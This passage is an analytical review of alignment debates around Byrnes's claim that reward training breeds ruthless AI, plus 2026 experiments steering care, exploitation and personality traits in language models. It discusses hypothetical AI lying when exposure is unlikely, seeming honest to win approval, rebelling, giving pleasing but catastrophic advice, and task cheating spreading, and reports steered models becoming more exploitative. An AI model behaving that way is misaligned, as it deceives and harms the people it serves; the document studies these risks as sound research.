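These experiments support the part of Byrnes's argument that concerns reward. Agents learned whatever behaviour earned points, including consideration for others when a programmer rewarded it. Piche and colleagues' result also suggests that decency learned by imitation can weaken when reward works against it. However, all of these games put agents in conflict or in a dilemma. A model that trains on arithmetic or computer code has nobody to exploit, so reward may not change how it treats people, unless it learns to cheat on its tasks and the cheating spreads to other behaviour.

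### Can an imitator stay decent as it learns?

Several commenters on Byrnes's post accept that reward training can make an agent ruthless but doubt that it must, because an AI built on imitation already has something like human aims when reward training begins. One commenter thinks developers could produce an AI like a very good scientist or entrepreneur, who pursues ambitious goals but has principles that rule out dangerous ones. This commenter gives such a character a better than 50% chance of surviving further training, but is less confident about superintelligence. Human behavior offers some support for this view, since people interpret new experiences in the light of values they already hold, and often notice when a goal they are chasing has drifted from what they care about.

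Byrnes replies that this works only while the AI learns little that is new. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find whole new sciences, as people have produced since the Stone Age. Without new human text, some process would have to select which of the models' ideas to keep. Errors would pile up if the models kept whatever seemed right. If they instead kept ideas that led to good results, they would be learning from consequences, and the influence of the original human text would shrink to almost nothing.

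If each round of learning replaces 5% of what a model has learned, only about 8% of the original remains after 50 rounds. One commenter proposes including character training in every round. If it makes up a fifth of the new material, about 26% of what the model has learned after 50 rounds will come from either the human original or character training, and that share will never fall below 20%. Decency therefore need not be diluted away, but the worry about what happens when it conflicts with results remains. In the robot example, the robot ended up doing more harm even though b never shrank.

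Another reply is that an AI could learn by imitation how people discover things, and so inherit their way of combining ambition with social instincts. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the learning process itself. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares current models with the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes. Developers have to change a model's weights to teach it something permanently.

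In a discussion of the post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, and then letting it read the textbooks. He predicts that the model could not extend the subject. For each word it writes, a model processes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, and he thinks these are too few to build up from matrices to the ideas that depend on them. He also thinks writing notes would not help, because the model would have to make sense of them from scratch at each new word. A human student's brain would change as she studied, so the textbook would begin to make sense after a few weeks.

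A critic in the same discussion argues that notes can do more than this. When a model writes down an insight, the explanation returns to its lowest layers as input, so the next step can start where the last one finished. Reward training might teach a model to write explanations that suit how it reads. The critic agrees that current models are bad at this but thinks larger ones may improve. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

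People accumulate knowledge mainly by teaching the next generation, rather than by changing one brain over thousands of years. Developers could likewise train each new model on the best work of its predecessors. This would avoid the problem of learning within a single model, but someone or something would still have to decide which work is best. If people decide, human values will continue to influence the models, but the process can move only as fast as people can read the work. If an automatic test decides, the later models will still be learning from consequences.

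One commenter objects from the opposite side that people are not such reassuring models. The commenter points to ruthlessness throughout history and asks whether those who expect minds to be kind have met many people outside their own circle. Imitation explains why an AI might be roughly as decent as the people it copies, but not why it would stay decent with more power than any of them has had.

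### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics tests how far language models can go beyond what people have written. Byrnes told Shapira in February 2026 that models do well on Olympiad problems because they have seen tens of thousands of similar ones. In the discussion of continual learning, he added that mathematicians said models had not produced useful new conceptual frames. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, which appeared before that autumn's results, similarly said that AI had found counterexamples and unexpected connections but had not developed a substantial new framework to solve a problem. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) judged that mathematical discovery had sped up only somewhat.

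In October OpenAI released results on hundreds of mathematical problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that all 372 papers contained "clever new ideas", which mathematicians could use to do new things once they understood them. In November AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years, and a computer checked the proof. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

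The training data contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy, so the results refute the crude view that language models only rearrange what people have already done. Byrnes's view is narrower. In February he allowed that a model might come up with a major new concept when existing knowledge had brought it close, but he doubted that it could then absorb the concept, play with it for months and build further concepts on top. A proof may need many new ideas in sequence, so the autumn results make this position harder to hold, but nobody has yet left models alone for long enough to see whether they would build a field. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) reports being about 50% more productive with AI, which is good at some parts of the job and still bad at others.

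What these results imply about the relation between competence and care depends on where the new ability came from. If it came mostly from imitation, then imitation can produce much more ability than Byrnes supposed, and an AI could become extremely capable while keeping the decency of the people it imitates. If it came mostly from reward, then the layer of consequentialism is no longer thin, and his argument predicts that the most capable models should be getting more ruthless. But a proof affects nobody's welfare, so even extensive reward training in mathematics might teach a model nothing about how to treat people. To find out, researchers would have to compare versions of one model before and after reward training, measuring both their mathematical ability and their conduct towards people.

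### Adding social drives to the reward

If Byrnes is right that learning from consequences does not produce care, developers will have to supply it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers how they might do so in an AI that learns by planning and reward, as he believes the brain does. Programmers can write whatever they like into such an AI's reward, and he suggests including two of the drives that he thinks evolution built into the human brain's reward.

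*Sympathy Reward* makes an agent feel good when it thinks a friend is happy and bad when it thinks a friend is suffering. *Approval Reward* makes it feel good when someone it likes or admires thinks well of it. In people, according to Byrnes, approval gradually turns into pride, and someone who sees themselves as honest will be honest even when no one is watching. Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a very capable agent, because it might maximise pleasure most reliably by strapping everyone down and drugging them. Pride in respecting people's wishes is meant to prevent this.

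Byrnes thinks that the same human circuits also produce spite. When we regard someone as an enemy, sympathy turns into pleasure at their suffering, and the wish for approval turns into a wish to provoke them. On this account kindness and cruelty are bundled in people, and a programmer could separate them by fixing the setting so that the AI treats everyone as a friend. But he is not certain that they can be separated without side effects. An agent may understand an emotion in others partly by briefly simulating it, so an AI with no capacity for spite might be worse at empathising. He suggests that the AI may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

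He discusses three ways the plan could fail. One is that the AI might draw its *moral circle* in the wrong place. People's social instincts respond to faces, voices and movement, and can exclude other people or extend to a teddy bear. An AI that ignored human suffering would be a disaster, and one that cared deeply about teddy bears would waste resources that people need.

Honesty might also depend on the risk of exposure. Suppose an agent gains 5 from a lie and loses 100 if exposed. With a 10% chance of exposure, lying is worth 5 − 10 = −5. A better liar with a 1% chance of exposure gains 5 − 1 = 4, so it lies. If the agent also takes pride in honesty, and loses 8 by lying whether or not anyone finds out, lying is worth −4 at a 1% risk and −3 at no risk. Byrnes argues both sides and concludes that motives like this pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they develop only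 under particular conditions.

Finally, the wish to produce happiness might slowly override the pride. An AI that would never break a social norm might still gradually change the norms, leading to a world of drugged contentment. Byrnes replies that a far-sighted AI could notice this pattern and disapprove of it. He adds that some intermediate strength of sympathy should work, since very strong sympathy would override every other motive and very weak sympathy would have no effect. But with the box-moving robot, a weight on harm that was high enough for a poor search was too low for a better one, so programmers might have to find the right balance again whenever the AI became more able.

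How an AI acquires its pride matters too. If it seeks a chosen person's approval, it will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because approval at the time depends on seeming honest. Byrnes would rather make the AI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding. He hopes it will then come to admire people who have the same tastes, and to take pride in sharing the truth. He expects this plan to fail, but it is still his favourite because every alternative he can think of seems worse.

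One commenter proposes making the AI averse to risk instead of making it care about people. Suppose a sure $500 gives the AI 90% of the satisfaction it would get from ruling the universe. A rebellion with an even chance of success is then worth only 50%, so the AI prefers the money. Byrnes answers that such an AI would also choose a sure $500 for advice that pleases its employers over a 60% chance of persuading them of an unwelcome truth, even if the pleasing advice leads to catastrophe. This agent has a cautious self-interested disposition and no prosocial one, so it would behave well only as long as the payments favoured doing so.

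To build the social drives, programmers would first need a way to make the reward depend on what people feel. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI learn about emotions by watching people, for instance in online videos, and then having programmers find and label the matching concepts inside its network. If they keep training the AI on these labels, it may eventually reach situations where the labels no longer reflect anyone's welfare, but if they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons lose their meaning. Byrnes used to associate stopping with a less ruthless AI. He now thinks that stopping by itself produces something more like phobias and caution, and that kindness depends on whether the reward is tied to the right thing, such as the AI's belief that other people are happy.

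## Steering single traits inside a language model

Byrnes's plan for social drives would require programmers to find concepts inside an AI's network and tie them to its reward. Researchers can already run a simpler experiment on language models, in which they steer a single trait and see what else changes.

Three experiments from 2026 tried to steer single traits close to care and self-interest. All three appeared to change how a model treated other people, but it is less clear which disposition they changed.

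### Making a model more exploitative

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 140 statements from four questionnaires on Dark Triad traits. The model commented on each statement in two or three sentences, once while playing a manipulative character and once while playing a kind one. They then looked for the sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed most between the two sets of comments. The top three had the labels "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". When they repeated the search with 15 scenarios of their own, the manipulation feature came first again, but only two of the top five features matched those from the first search.

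Berg and Lulla next amplified all three features while the model completed a set of questionnaires and tasks, five times each. The behaviour score comes from 12 situations they wrote, such as whether to report a colleague's error for personal advantage. The model answered each with one digit from 1 to 5, and higher scores mean darker choices. The model also answered ten moral dilemmas, each with one version where causing harm achieves little and another where it achieves a lot.

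| Measure | Unsteered | Features amplified | Features suppressed | Told to be Machiavellian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour score (1–5) | 1.38 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 4.83 |
| Callousness (1–5) | 1.77 | 3.73 | 2.10 | 5.00 |
| Enjoyment of others' suffering (1–5) | 1.25 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 4.42 |
| Wish to help (1–5) | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.83 |
| Cognitive empathy (1–5) | 3.92 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.27 |
| Harm endorsed when it achieves little | 20% | 48% | 40% | 40% |
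| Harm endorsed when it achieves a lot | 20% | 50% | 36% | 50% |

Amplifying the features at half the strength raised the behaviour score to 1.60, so the effect grew with the strength of amplification. Four of the 12 situations account for about three-quarters of the rise at full strength. The model became more willing to report the colleague's error and to claim credit for a team's work (both up from 2 to 4), to let a misunderstanding in its favour stand (2 to 3.6), and to retaliate against a public insult (2 to 3.4). The scores did not change in two situations about deception, where the model still refused to let a colleague take the blame for its mistake or to hide a car's defect from a buyer.

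Steering did not make the model approve of harm in general. The model's answers to five dilemmas about harming some people for a wider benefit, such as interrogating a suspect by force, did not change. Its answers to three others changed from refusal to approval, including one about hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Berg and Lulla point out that in these three the harm directly benefits the person who causes it.

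They conclude that antisocial tendencies in this model have separable parts, and that exploitation and deception may depend on different parts. They also think the steered model resembles people with Dark Triad traits, who supposedly understand others' feelings without sharing them.

### What the scores can support

The cognitive empathy score is the model's rating of its own skill at reading emotions, with no test of that skill. Telling the model to be Machiavellian raised this rating from 3.92 to 4.27. The instruction is very unlikely to have improved the skill, but manipulators are supposed to be good at reading people. The score therefore seems to depend on the character the model is playing, so it can't show that steering left any ability intact.

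Even the model's self-described cognitive empathy fell. Berg and Lulla report an effect size of 10.62 for the behaviour score, while psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Like the gaps that Campos and colleagues found in people, this figure is in standard deviations, but here the standard deviation measures variation between five runs of one model on the same questions. That variation is less than 0.1 points, so almost any consistent change produces a very large effect size. By the same calculation, the fall in cognitive empathy has an effect size of about 10.

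Comparing the changes in points is more informative. Callousness rose by 1.96 points, nearly half the length of the scale, while cognitive empathy fell by 0.42, about a tenth of it. The difference is one of degree, as it is in people with psychopathy.

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, steered how three models of 7 to 8 billion weights replied to people seeking support. A program trained on human ratings scored each reply from 0 to 2 for emotional acknowledgement and, separately, for the understanding it expressed. This method avoids relying on the models' descriptions of themselves. Steering towards emotional acknowledgement raised that score by about 0.1 in all three models. The score for understanding fell by 0.15 in one model and 0.08 in another, and did not change in the third. So making the replies more sympathetic did not make them express more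 understanding, though the scores do not measure whether the models understood correctly.

Berg and Lulla's strongest claim is that deception did not change, but part of their evidence is weak. They used a game in which the model sees what two options would pay itself and another player, then recommends one option to that player, who will trust it. The model gave the same answers in every condition, even when it was told to be Machiavellian, and its answers did not change when the researchers swapped the payoffs between the two options. When the model could explain itself, it sometimes said one option was better for itself when both paid it the same. A model this confused about the game would probably give the same answers whether or not it had become more deceptive.

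The two deception situations are better evidence. Under the Machiavellian instruction, the model averaged 4.83 across the 12 situations, or 58 points out of 60, so neither deception answer can have been below 3. The model will therefore choose deception under some conditions, but amplifying the three features did not bring it any closer to doing so. However, both answers started at 1, whereas the four that moved most started at 2, and a model that is almost certain of its answer may need stronger steering before the digit changes. This isn't the whole explanation, because one feature on its own raised the answer about ignoring bullying from 1 to 2. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has protected the model against lying in particular. Steering a version of the model from before that training could test this.

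### Do the three features work separately?

Berg and Lulla also amplified each feature alone. "Acting without consequences" had the broadest effect, raising approval from 20% to 50% for harm that achieves a lot. "Manipulation and control" increased exploitation but not aggression or callousness. "Disregard for societal expectations" strengthened the model's approval of harms it already accepted but did not lead it to approve of new ones.

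These different profiles are some evidence of separate parts. But Berg and Lulla's own figures suggest that the features' effects partly overlap. Together the features raised the behaviour score by 0.77, less than the 0.85 sum of their separate effects (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32). For harm that achieves a lot, the combined increase was 30 percentage points, while the separate increases add up to 56. Berg and Lulla instead claim that the features reinforce one another, because they say the combined effect on the behaviour score is larger than the sum.

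A few answers, such as the one about the convenient misunderstanding, did change much more when the researchers amplified all three features together. One-digit answers can produce this pattern even if the features don't reinforce each other. Suppose each feature moves the model 0.2 of the way from answering 2 to answering 3, and the digit changes at the halfway point. No feature alone changes the digit, but together they move the model 0.6 of the way, so it answers 3.

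A more serious anomaly is that suppressing the features increased the model's approval of harm. Approval rose from 20% to 40% for harm that achieves little and to 36% for harm that achieves a lot, and callousness rose slightly too. If the features cause the model to approve of harm, suppressing them should reduce its approval, or at least not increase it. Perhaps any sizeable disturbance makes this model more willing to approve of harm. Amplifying randomly chosen features at the same strength would test that, but Berg and Lulla did not do so.

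Berg and Lulla also tried three features found by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic". These raised the model's self-reported Dark Triad score from 2.56 to 2.96 but left the behaviour score at 1.33. They infer that features found by keyword change only how a model describes itself, whereas features found by comparing responses change what it does. Yet the keyword features raised approval of harm to 46% and 56%, about as much as the features found by comparing responses did.

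The test also favoured the features found by comparing responses. Berg and Lulla chose how many of these to amplify, and how strongly, by looking for large effects on the behaviour score and the Dark Triad questionnaire, then used the same settings for the keyword features. They could not amplify much more than they did, because amplifying five features made nine of the 12 behaviour answers unusable.

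Exploitation, like a small gift in the dictator game, could come from less care for others or from more self-interest. The falling wish to help and the rising callousness suggest less care, but both come from the model's descriptions of itself. No task let the model gain something without affecting anyone else, so none measured self-interest separately.

### Adding altruism and taking it away

Sun and Zhang measured behaviour in money games, where the size of a change in the model's choice can be measured. They used Qwen 2.5-7B, an Alibaba model a tenth the size of Berg and Lulla's. To sharpen the contrast between the paired responses used to compute their altruism direction, they had a second language model rate each response to the moral dilemmas for altruism from 0 to 100, and kept only the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other scored less. They added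 the direction at layer 20 of Qwen's 28.

Without steering, the model gave away $15 of its $100 in the dictator game. At a steering strength of 3, it gave away $55. Its explanations also used the word "kind" about once per response, compared with once in 50 responses without steering.

Subtracting the direction had a much smaller effect. Gifts fell slightly at strengths down to −2 but rose again at more negative strengths. So did the model's offers in the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide $100 and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie on different axes inside the model, so that removing one does not produce the other.

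If Sun and Zhang are right, this is important evidence for separability. But a model that starts by giving $15 can give at most $15 less and up to $85 more. They acknowledge that the model may already be self-interested. When they instructed it to be self-interested, its altruism ratings also stayed close to those it received with no instruction.

A floor explains why gifts barely fell, but not why they later rose. Degraded output could explain the rise. Suppose steering lowers the typical gift to $10 but also makes a fifth of the answers random numbers between 0 and 100. The random answers average $50, so the overall average is 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $50 = $18, which is higher than the original $15 even though the model gives less whenever it answers coherently. Sun and Zhang did find that coherence fell at high strengths. The spread of the individual gifts would help show whether this happened,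 because random answers should scatter across the whole range.

Another possible reason is that Sun and Zhang's five instructions for discouraging altruism did not describe plain greed. One told the model to emphasise reciprocity and fair exchange, and another told it to help others only when this required little sacrifice or brought something in return. A person who followed these instructions would be careful with money but might still offer a fair split in the ultimatum game, because the other player may refuse a greedy offer. Subtracting the altruism direction may therefore have pushed the model towards prudence rather than selfishness.

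The effect of subtracting a direction can depend heavily on the model. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) built a direction for the willingness to interrupt a task to help someone in need. In Qwen 2.5-7B, adding it made responses more empathetic and subtracting it made them more strategic, and the text stayed coherent even at the strongest settings of each. In an uncensored 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the direction worked in 94% of tests, but subtracting it produced empty answers or the word "move" repeated many times.

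The lopsided result in the Llama model is not evidence about whether empathy has an opposite, because the model had stopped answering. The success with Qwen does not answer that question for Sun and Zhang's experiment either. Cadile contrasted empathy with efficiency, so a model with the resulting direction subtracted detects that someone is being harassed but keeps collecting coins, neglecting the person for a task that brings the model itself no gain.

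### Forgiving words, unforgiving choices

Sun and Zhang built a second direction for forgiveness and tested it in games where the other player had behaved badly. In the *trust game*, one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the recipient decides how much to send back. The researchers told the model that its partner had kept everything last time. As they strengthened the direction, a language model judging the responses rated them as more forgiving, but the steered model sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence carefully and offered around $30 as a first step. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and to mention what it might gain by investing.

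Steering for altruism had a similar effect in a game about making amends, where the model had previously caused another player to lose $100. At the highest steering strength, altruism ratings tripled, but the amount the model offered rose by only half. The same internal change can therefore have quite different effects on how warm the model sounds and how prosocially it acts, and a judge who reads the model's explanation may rate it as more generous than its offer was.

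The choices are an imperfect measure of forgiveness, however. In one game, the model had to choose between two partners for the trust game. The first had returned a fair share in eight of ten earlier games, and the second in only two. If a fair share is half of the tripled money, sending $100 brings back an average of $120 from the first and $30 from the second. Picking the second would count as forgiving, but a forgiving person might reasonably decline to give up an average of $90.

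Generosity in such games can also depend on what a player expects from others. Sun and Zhang built separate directions for expecting other people to be altruistic or forgiving. These directions changed the model's predictions about other players more than the directions for its own altruism and forgiveness did, so the model seems to represent its own conduct at least partly separately from other people's. Expectations cannot explain the rise from $15 to $55 in the dictator game, because the other player makes no decision.

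### One vector that moves giving both ways

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, achieved the two-way control that Sun and Zhang had not. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that it was either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker", changing nothing else in the prompt, and asked how much of its $100 it would give to another player. The model gave 49.1% on average as a generous decision maker, 22.1% as a selfish one, and 46.4% with neither word in the prompt.

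They then searched for sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed between the two prompts. To avoid features tied to one wording, they kept only those that differed in the same direction across eight more pairs of prompts. These pairs changed the sum to $20, for instance, or replaced "generous" with "prosocial". This left 2,048 features, about one in 4,000.

The researchers used *activation patching* to test whether these features affect giving. They ran the model with the generous prompt but overwrote the selected features with their values from the selfish prompt. The average gift fell from 49.1% to 30.5%, which is 69% of the way to the selfish level.

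The researchers also grouped some of the features by the kind of question that activated them. Patching 328 features that were most active on reasoning problems, such as school mathematics, lowered the gift by 10.3 percentage points. Patching 327 that were most active on quick judgements, such as whether a film review was positive, lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching 327 chosen at random from the remaining candidates lowered it by 0.5. Berg and Lulla's experiment lacks this kind of control.

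To steer the model, they combined the differences in the 655 classified features into one vector and added it to the model with the neutral prompt. Adding the vector concentrated the gifts at an equal split, and subtracting it shifted them towards zero. The vector also worked in games that were not used to build it. In the trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money, compared with 43.2% when the vector was added and 2.8% when it was subtracted. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game also rose when the vector was added and fell when it was subtracted.

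The two-way effect makes it more plausible that a floor effect explains Sun and Zhang's lopsided result. Their model started at $15, which left little room for a decrease, while this one started at $46.40 and could fall much further. The comparison is only suggestive, since the models and the methods also differ.

Zhang and colleagues describe what they found as altruism, but several of their results fit a preference for equal division at least as well:

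- Stronger steering piled the gifts up at half instead of moving them beyond it.
- Adding the vector also made the model demand more when it was the one receiving an offer in the ultimatum game. A more altruistic player should accept less, but one who insists on equality should hold out for more.
- Many of the features make particular words more likely, such as "split", "50" and "zero". Patching features of this kind changed the gifts considerably, while patching features tied to emotional words such as "sad" or "happy" changed almost nothing.

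A feature that makes the word "zero" more likely could lower a gift simply because the answer has to be a number. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues steered the model on three short reasoning puzzles, including a version of the bat-and-ball price problem. The answers hardly changed, so the vector doesn't push every number up or down.

The puzzles are a weaker check than they appear, because none of them involves dividing anything. If the vector promotes equal splits, it should change how the model divides 100 marbles between two jars but not its answer about the price of a ball. Steering also affected two tasks with no second player, in which the model divided $100 between a safe and a risky investment or between today and next year. Care for others should make no difference to either task. Three puzzles are also too few to show that the model's general ability was unharmed. The researchers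 would need a longer test at the same steering strength to show that.

### One axis or two?

Zhang and colleagues built their vector by subtracting selfish activity from generous activity. This treats generosity and selfishness as opposite ends of a single scale from the start, so successful steering in both directions can't show that they are.

Suppose a model represented care and self-interest as two separate numbers. The generous prompt sets them to (3, 1) and the selfish prompt sets them to (1, 3), so the steering vector, which is the difference between them, is (2, −2). Adding this vector raises care and lowers self-interest, and subtracting it does the reverse. Gifts therefore rise and fall smoothly even though the model has two independent dispositions.

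A neutral prompt can distinguish the possibilities. If it produces (1, 1), the generous prompt has changed only care, by (2, 0), and the selfish prompt has changed only self-interest, by (0, 2). If it produces (2, 2), the changes are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are opposite directions along one axis. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) illustrate the two kinds of comparison with film reviews. One can compare "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful", which expresses the opposite opinion, or with "This film lasts two hours", which expresses no opinion.

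Positive and negative sentiment show how steering should work when two opposite traits lie on one axis. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), a sentiment vector succeeded on 64% of positive prompts and 16% of negative ones, and the reversed vector succeeded on 21% and 72%. Sun and Zhang found no such rough symmetry for altruism, but their model also did not start in the middle of the range.

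There is some reason to expect care and self-interest to lie on a single axis. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) describes an influential theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that arranges human values in a circle, with self-enhancement, such as the pursuit of status, opposite concern for others. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built a direction for each of 20 values by comparing answers that expressed the value with neutral answers. With the methods that best reproduced Schwartz's circle, steering towards one value tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. But the match with the theory was only moderate, and it was weaker in models trained to follow instructions, the kind used in all three experiments.

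Comparing a prompt that asks for generosity with a neutral one can capture the effect of requesting any character at all, as well as the effect of requesting a generous one. For example, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Plain instructions to use one framework raised its score and lowered the other's, but the two vectors moved both scores in the same direction and sometimes produced word-for-word identical answers. Each vector mostly contained a general request to apply some ethical framework.

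Xu and Sun therefore recommend testing every vector against one built the same way for a competing target. To apply this to care and self-interest, researchers would build one vector from caring and neutral responses and another from selfish and neutral responses. They would then count how many sums the model chooses to do when only it earns points, and when only someone else does.

| Change to the model | If there is one axis | If there are two |
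|---|---|---|
| Add care | works more for others, less for itself | works more for others, as much for itself |
| Add self-interest | works more for itself, less for others | works more for itself, as much for others |

The model would have to start in the middle of the range on both tasks, so that each score could move either way. Steering with random vectors of the same strength would show how much any disturbance changes the scores, and a mathematics test would detect damage to the model's competence. The hardest part may be finding a reward that affects the model's choices. If points don't affect the model, the number of sums it does will be arbitrary and won't measure self-interest. Researchers would first have to check that it does more sums when each one earns more points.

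Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment in several models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that steering works much better for some concepts, prompts and layers than for others. More recent work on economic games has used small models. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) replaced the fixed vector with an adjustment that varies with the text and tested it in the dictator and ultimatum games, but its text-generation tests used models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights. Berg and Lulla's model is several times larger than any of these, but they did not test it in a game where it could give anything away.

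## Whether trait directions in a model are independent

Comparing the trait directions themselves seems like a quicker way to find out whether a model has one axis or two. If the directions for two traits don't overlap, steering one trait should not affect the other. Researchers have made this comparison mainly for the *Big Five*, the most widely used set of personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and have reached conflicting conclusions.

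### How directions overlap

The *cosine* of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (*orthogonal*) and −1 if they are opposite. For directions of length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. If kindness is (1, 0) and assertiveness is (0.5, 0.87), the cosine is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.5.

The same sum, applied to a model's activity and a trait direction, gives the model's reading on that trait. Adding one unit of the kindness direction therefore raises the assertiveness reading by 0.5. To prevent this, researchers can subtract the shared part from the kindness direction:

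(1, 0) − 0.5 × (0.5, 0.87) = (0.75, −0.43)

Adding the new direction doesn't change the assertiveness reading, but it raises kindness by only 0.75, so the researchers have to increase the steering strength by a third to get the same effect.

However, this guarantee holds only at the layer where the direction is added. If a later layer adds 0.5 to assertiveness for every unit of kindness, the two traits will still rise together in the model's answers.

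### Two opposite conclusions

Agreeableness is the Big Five trait closest to a prosocial disposition. Extraversion is the closest to drive because it includes assertiveness, though it also includes talkativeness, which has little to do with pursuing one's own gain. Researchers usually place self-interest at the low end of agreeableness. They can therefore use the Big Five to test whether kindness is tied to assertiveness, but in doing so they assume that kindness and self-interest are opposites.

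Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, built Big Five directions in two models with 8 billion weights each. They steered towards and away from each trait, interviewed the model with questions from a personality questionnaire, and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 5. They also tried several ways of removing the overlap between directions. The strictest adjusts all five directions together until every cosine is zero. With that version, the gaps between steering towards a trait and steering away from it were:

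| Model and steered trait | Change in extraversion | Change in agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraversion | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 2.44 | 3.67 |
| Ministral, extraversion | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| Ministral, agreeableness | 2.22 | 2.78 |

In Ministral, the extraversion direction changed agreeableness almost as much as it changed extraversion, even though the two directions no longer overlapped. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the traits are coupled inside the models.

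The scoring may exaggerate the coupling. The scores for extraversion steering all fall on eighths of a point and those for agreeableness steering on ninths, and the standard 44-item questionnaire has eight questions about extraversion and nine about agreeableness. The judge apparently rated all five traits from answers to questions about the steered trait alone. It might therefore rate someone who loves parties as more agreeable than someone who dreads them, even if both would help a neighbour equally.

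The coupling in Llama also depends on how the researchers removed the overlap between directions. Another version takes the traits in order and subtracts from each direction whatever it shares with earlier ones. In Llama, this produced an extraversion direction with the wrong sign. With the sign flipped, it raises extraversion by 3.13 points and lowers agreeableness by 0.88. The direction in the table raised extraversion by about as much but also raised agreeableness, so a blend of the two might raise extraversion without affecting agreeableness. In Ministral, both versions raised agreeableness by about 3 points, so the coupling there seems to depend less on the method.

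Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, concluded instead that traits have approximately orthogonal directions, which researchers can add and subtract to compose a personality. They built a direction for each end of each trait. In one test, they fixed the strength of the "outgoing" direction and varied that of the "compassionate" direction from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4 on a 100-point scale, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1.

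This was a weaker test than Bhandari and colleagues' because the unsteered model already scored 90.8 for compassion. Agreeableness moved across 13% of its scale, compared with 92% in Llama. The side effect was smaller even in proportion, with extraversion moving 15% as far as agreeableness, compared with 66% in Llama. The choice of traits may explain part of this difference. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that combined traits undermined each other only when steering could readily change both, and that traits a model already showed acted as anchors. Feng and colleagues' model already showed compassion.

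Feng and colleagues' direction for self-interest had little effect. At a strength of 2, it raised the self-interest score from 7.7 to only 20.8, whereas the "careless" direction raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 96.2. They attribute the weak effect to safety training. Because self-interest increased so little, the experiment can't show whether compassion would remain after a large increase.

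Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, provide some evidence that the coupling in Llama is not rigid. They used the same Llama model as Bhandari and colleagues and tried to make it more extraverted, less agreeable and more neurotic at the same time. Directions trained separately interfered with one another, so Hoppe and colleagues trained each new direction on activity that the earlier ones had already shifted, so that it worked in combination with them.

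| Steering method | Extraversion (1–5) | Agreeableness (1–5) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Directions trained separately | 3.62 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Directions trained in sequence | 4.20 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Compared with the sequential method, the separately trained directions changed the traits less and made the writing much less natural, as measured by *perplexity*, or how improbable a text is. The sequential method made the model more outgoing and less agreeable without changing its scores on two standard tests, one of truthfulness and one of common sense. But Hoppe and colleagues applied all the directions together, so the result doesn't show that the extraversion direction alone would leave agreeableness unchanged. The personality scores also come from short sentences in which the model described itself, not from anything it did for anyone.

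### Effective rank

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, compares whole sets of traits in three model families. Directions for the Big Five and for the Myers-Briggs personality types had an effective rank of 97–99%, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal. For a looser collection of traits, the effective rank was 85%.

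Effective rank estimates how many separate dimensions a set of directions uses. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), define it from the set's *singular values*, which measure how far the set extends along each of several perpendicular axes. Dividing each singular value by their total gives a share p, and then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p·ln p)

Two orthogonal directions of length 1 have singular values of 1 and 1, and an effective rank of 2. Two identical directions have singular values of 1.41 and 0, and an effective rank of 1. If the cosine between the directions is 0.5, the singular values are 1.22 and 0.71, or 63% and 37% of their sum. The effective rank is then 1.93, which is 96% of the maximum.

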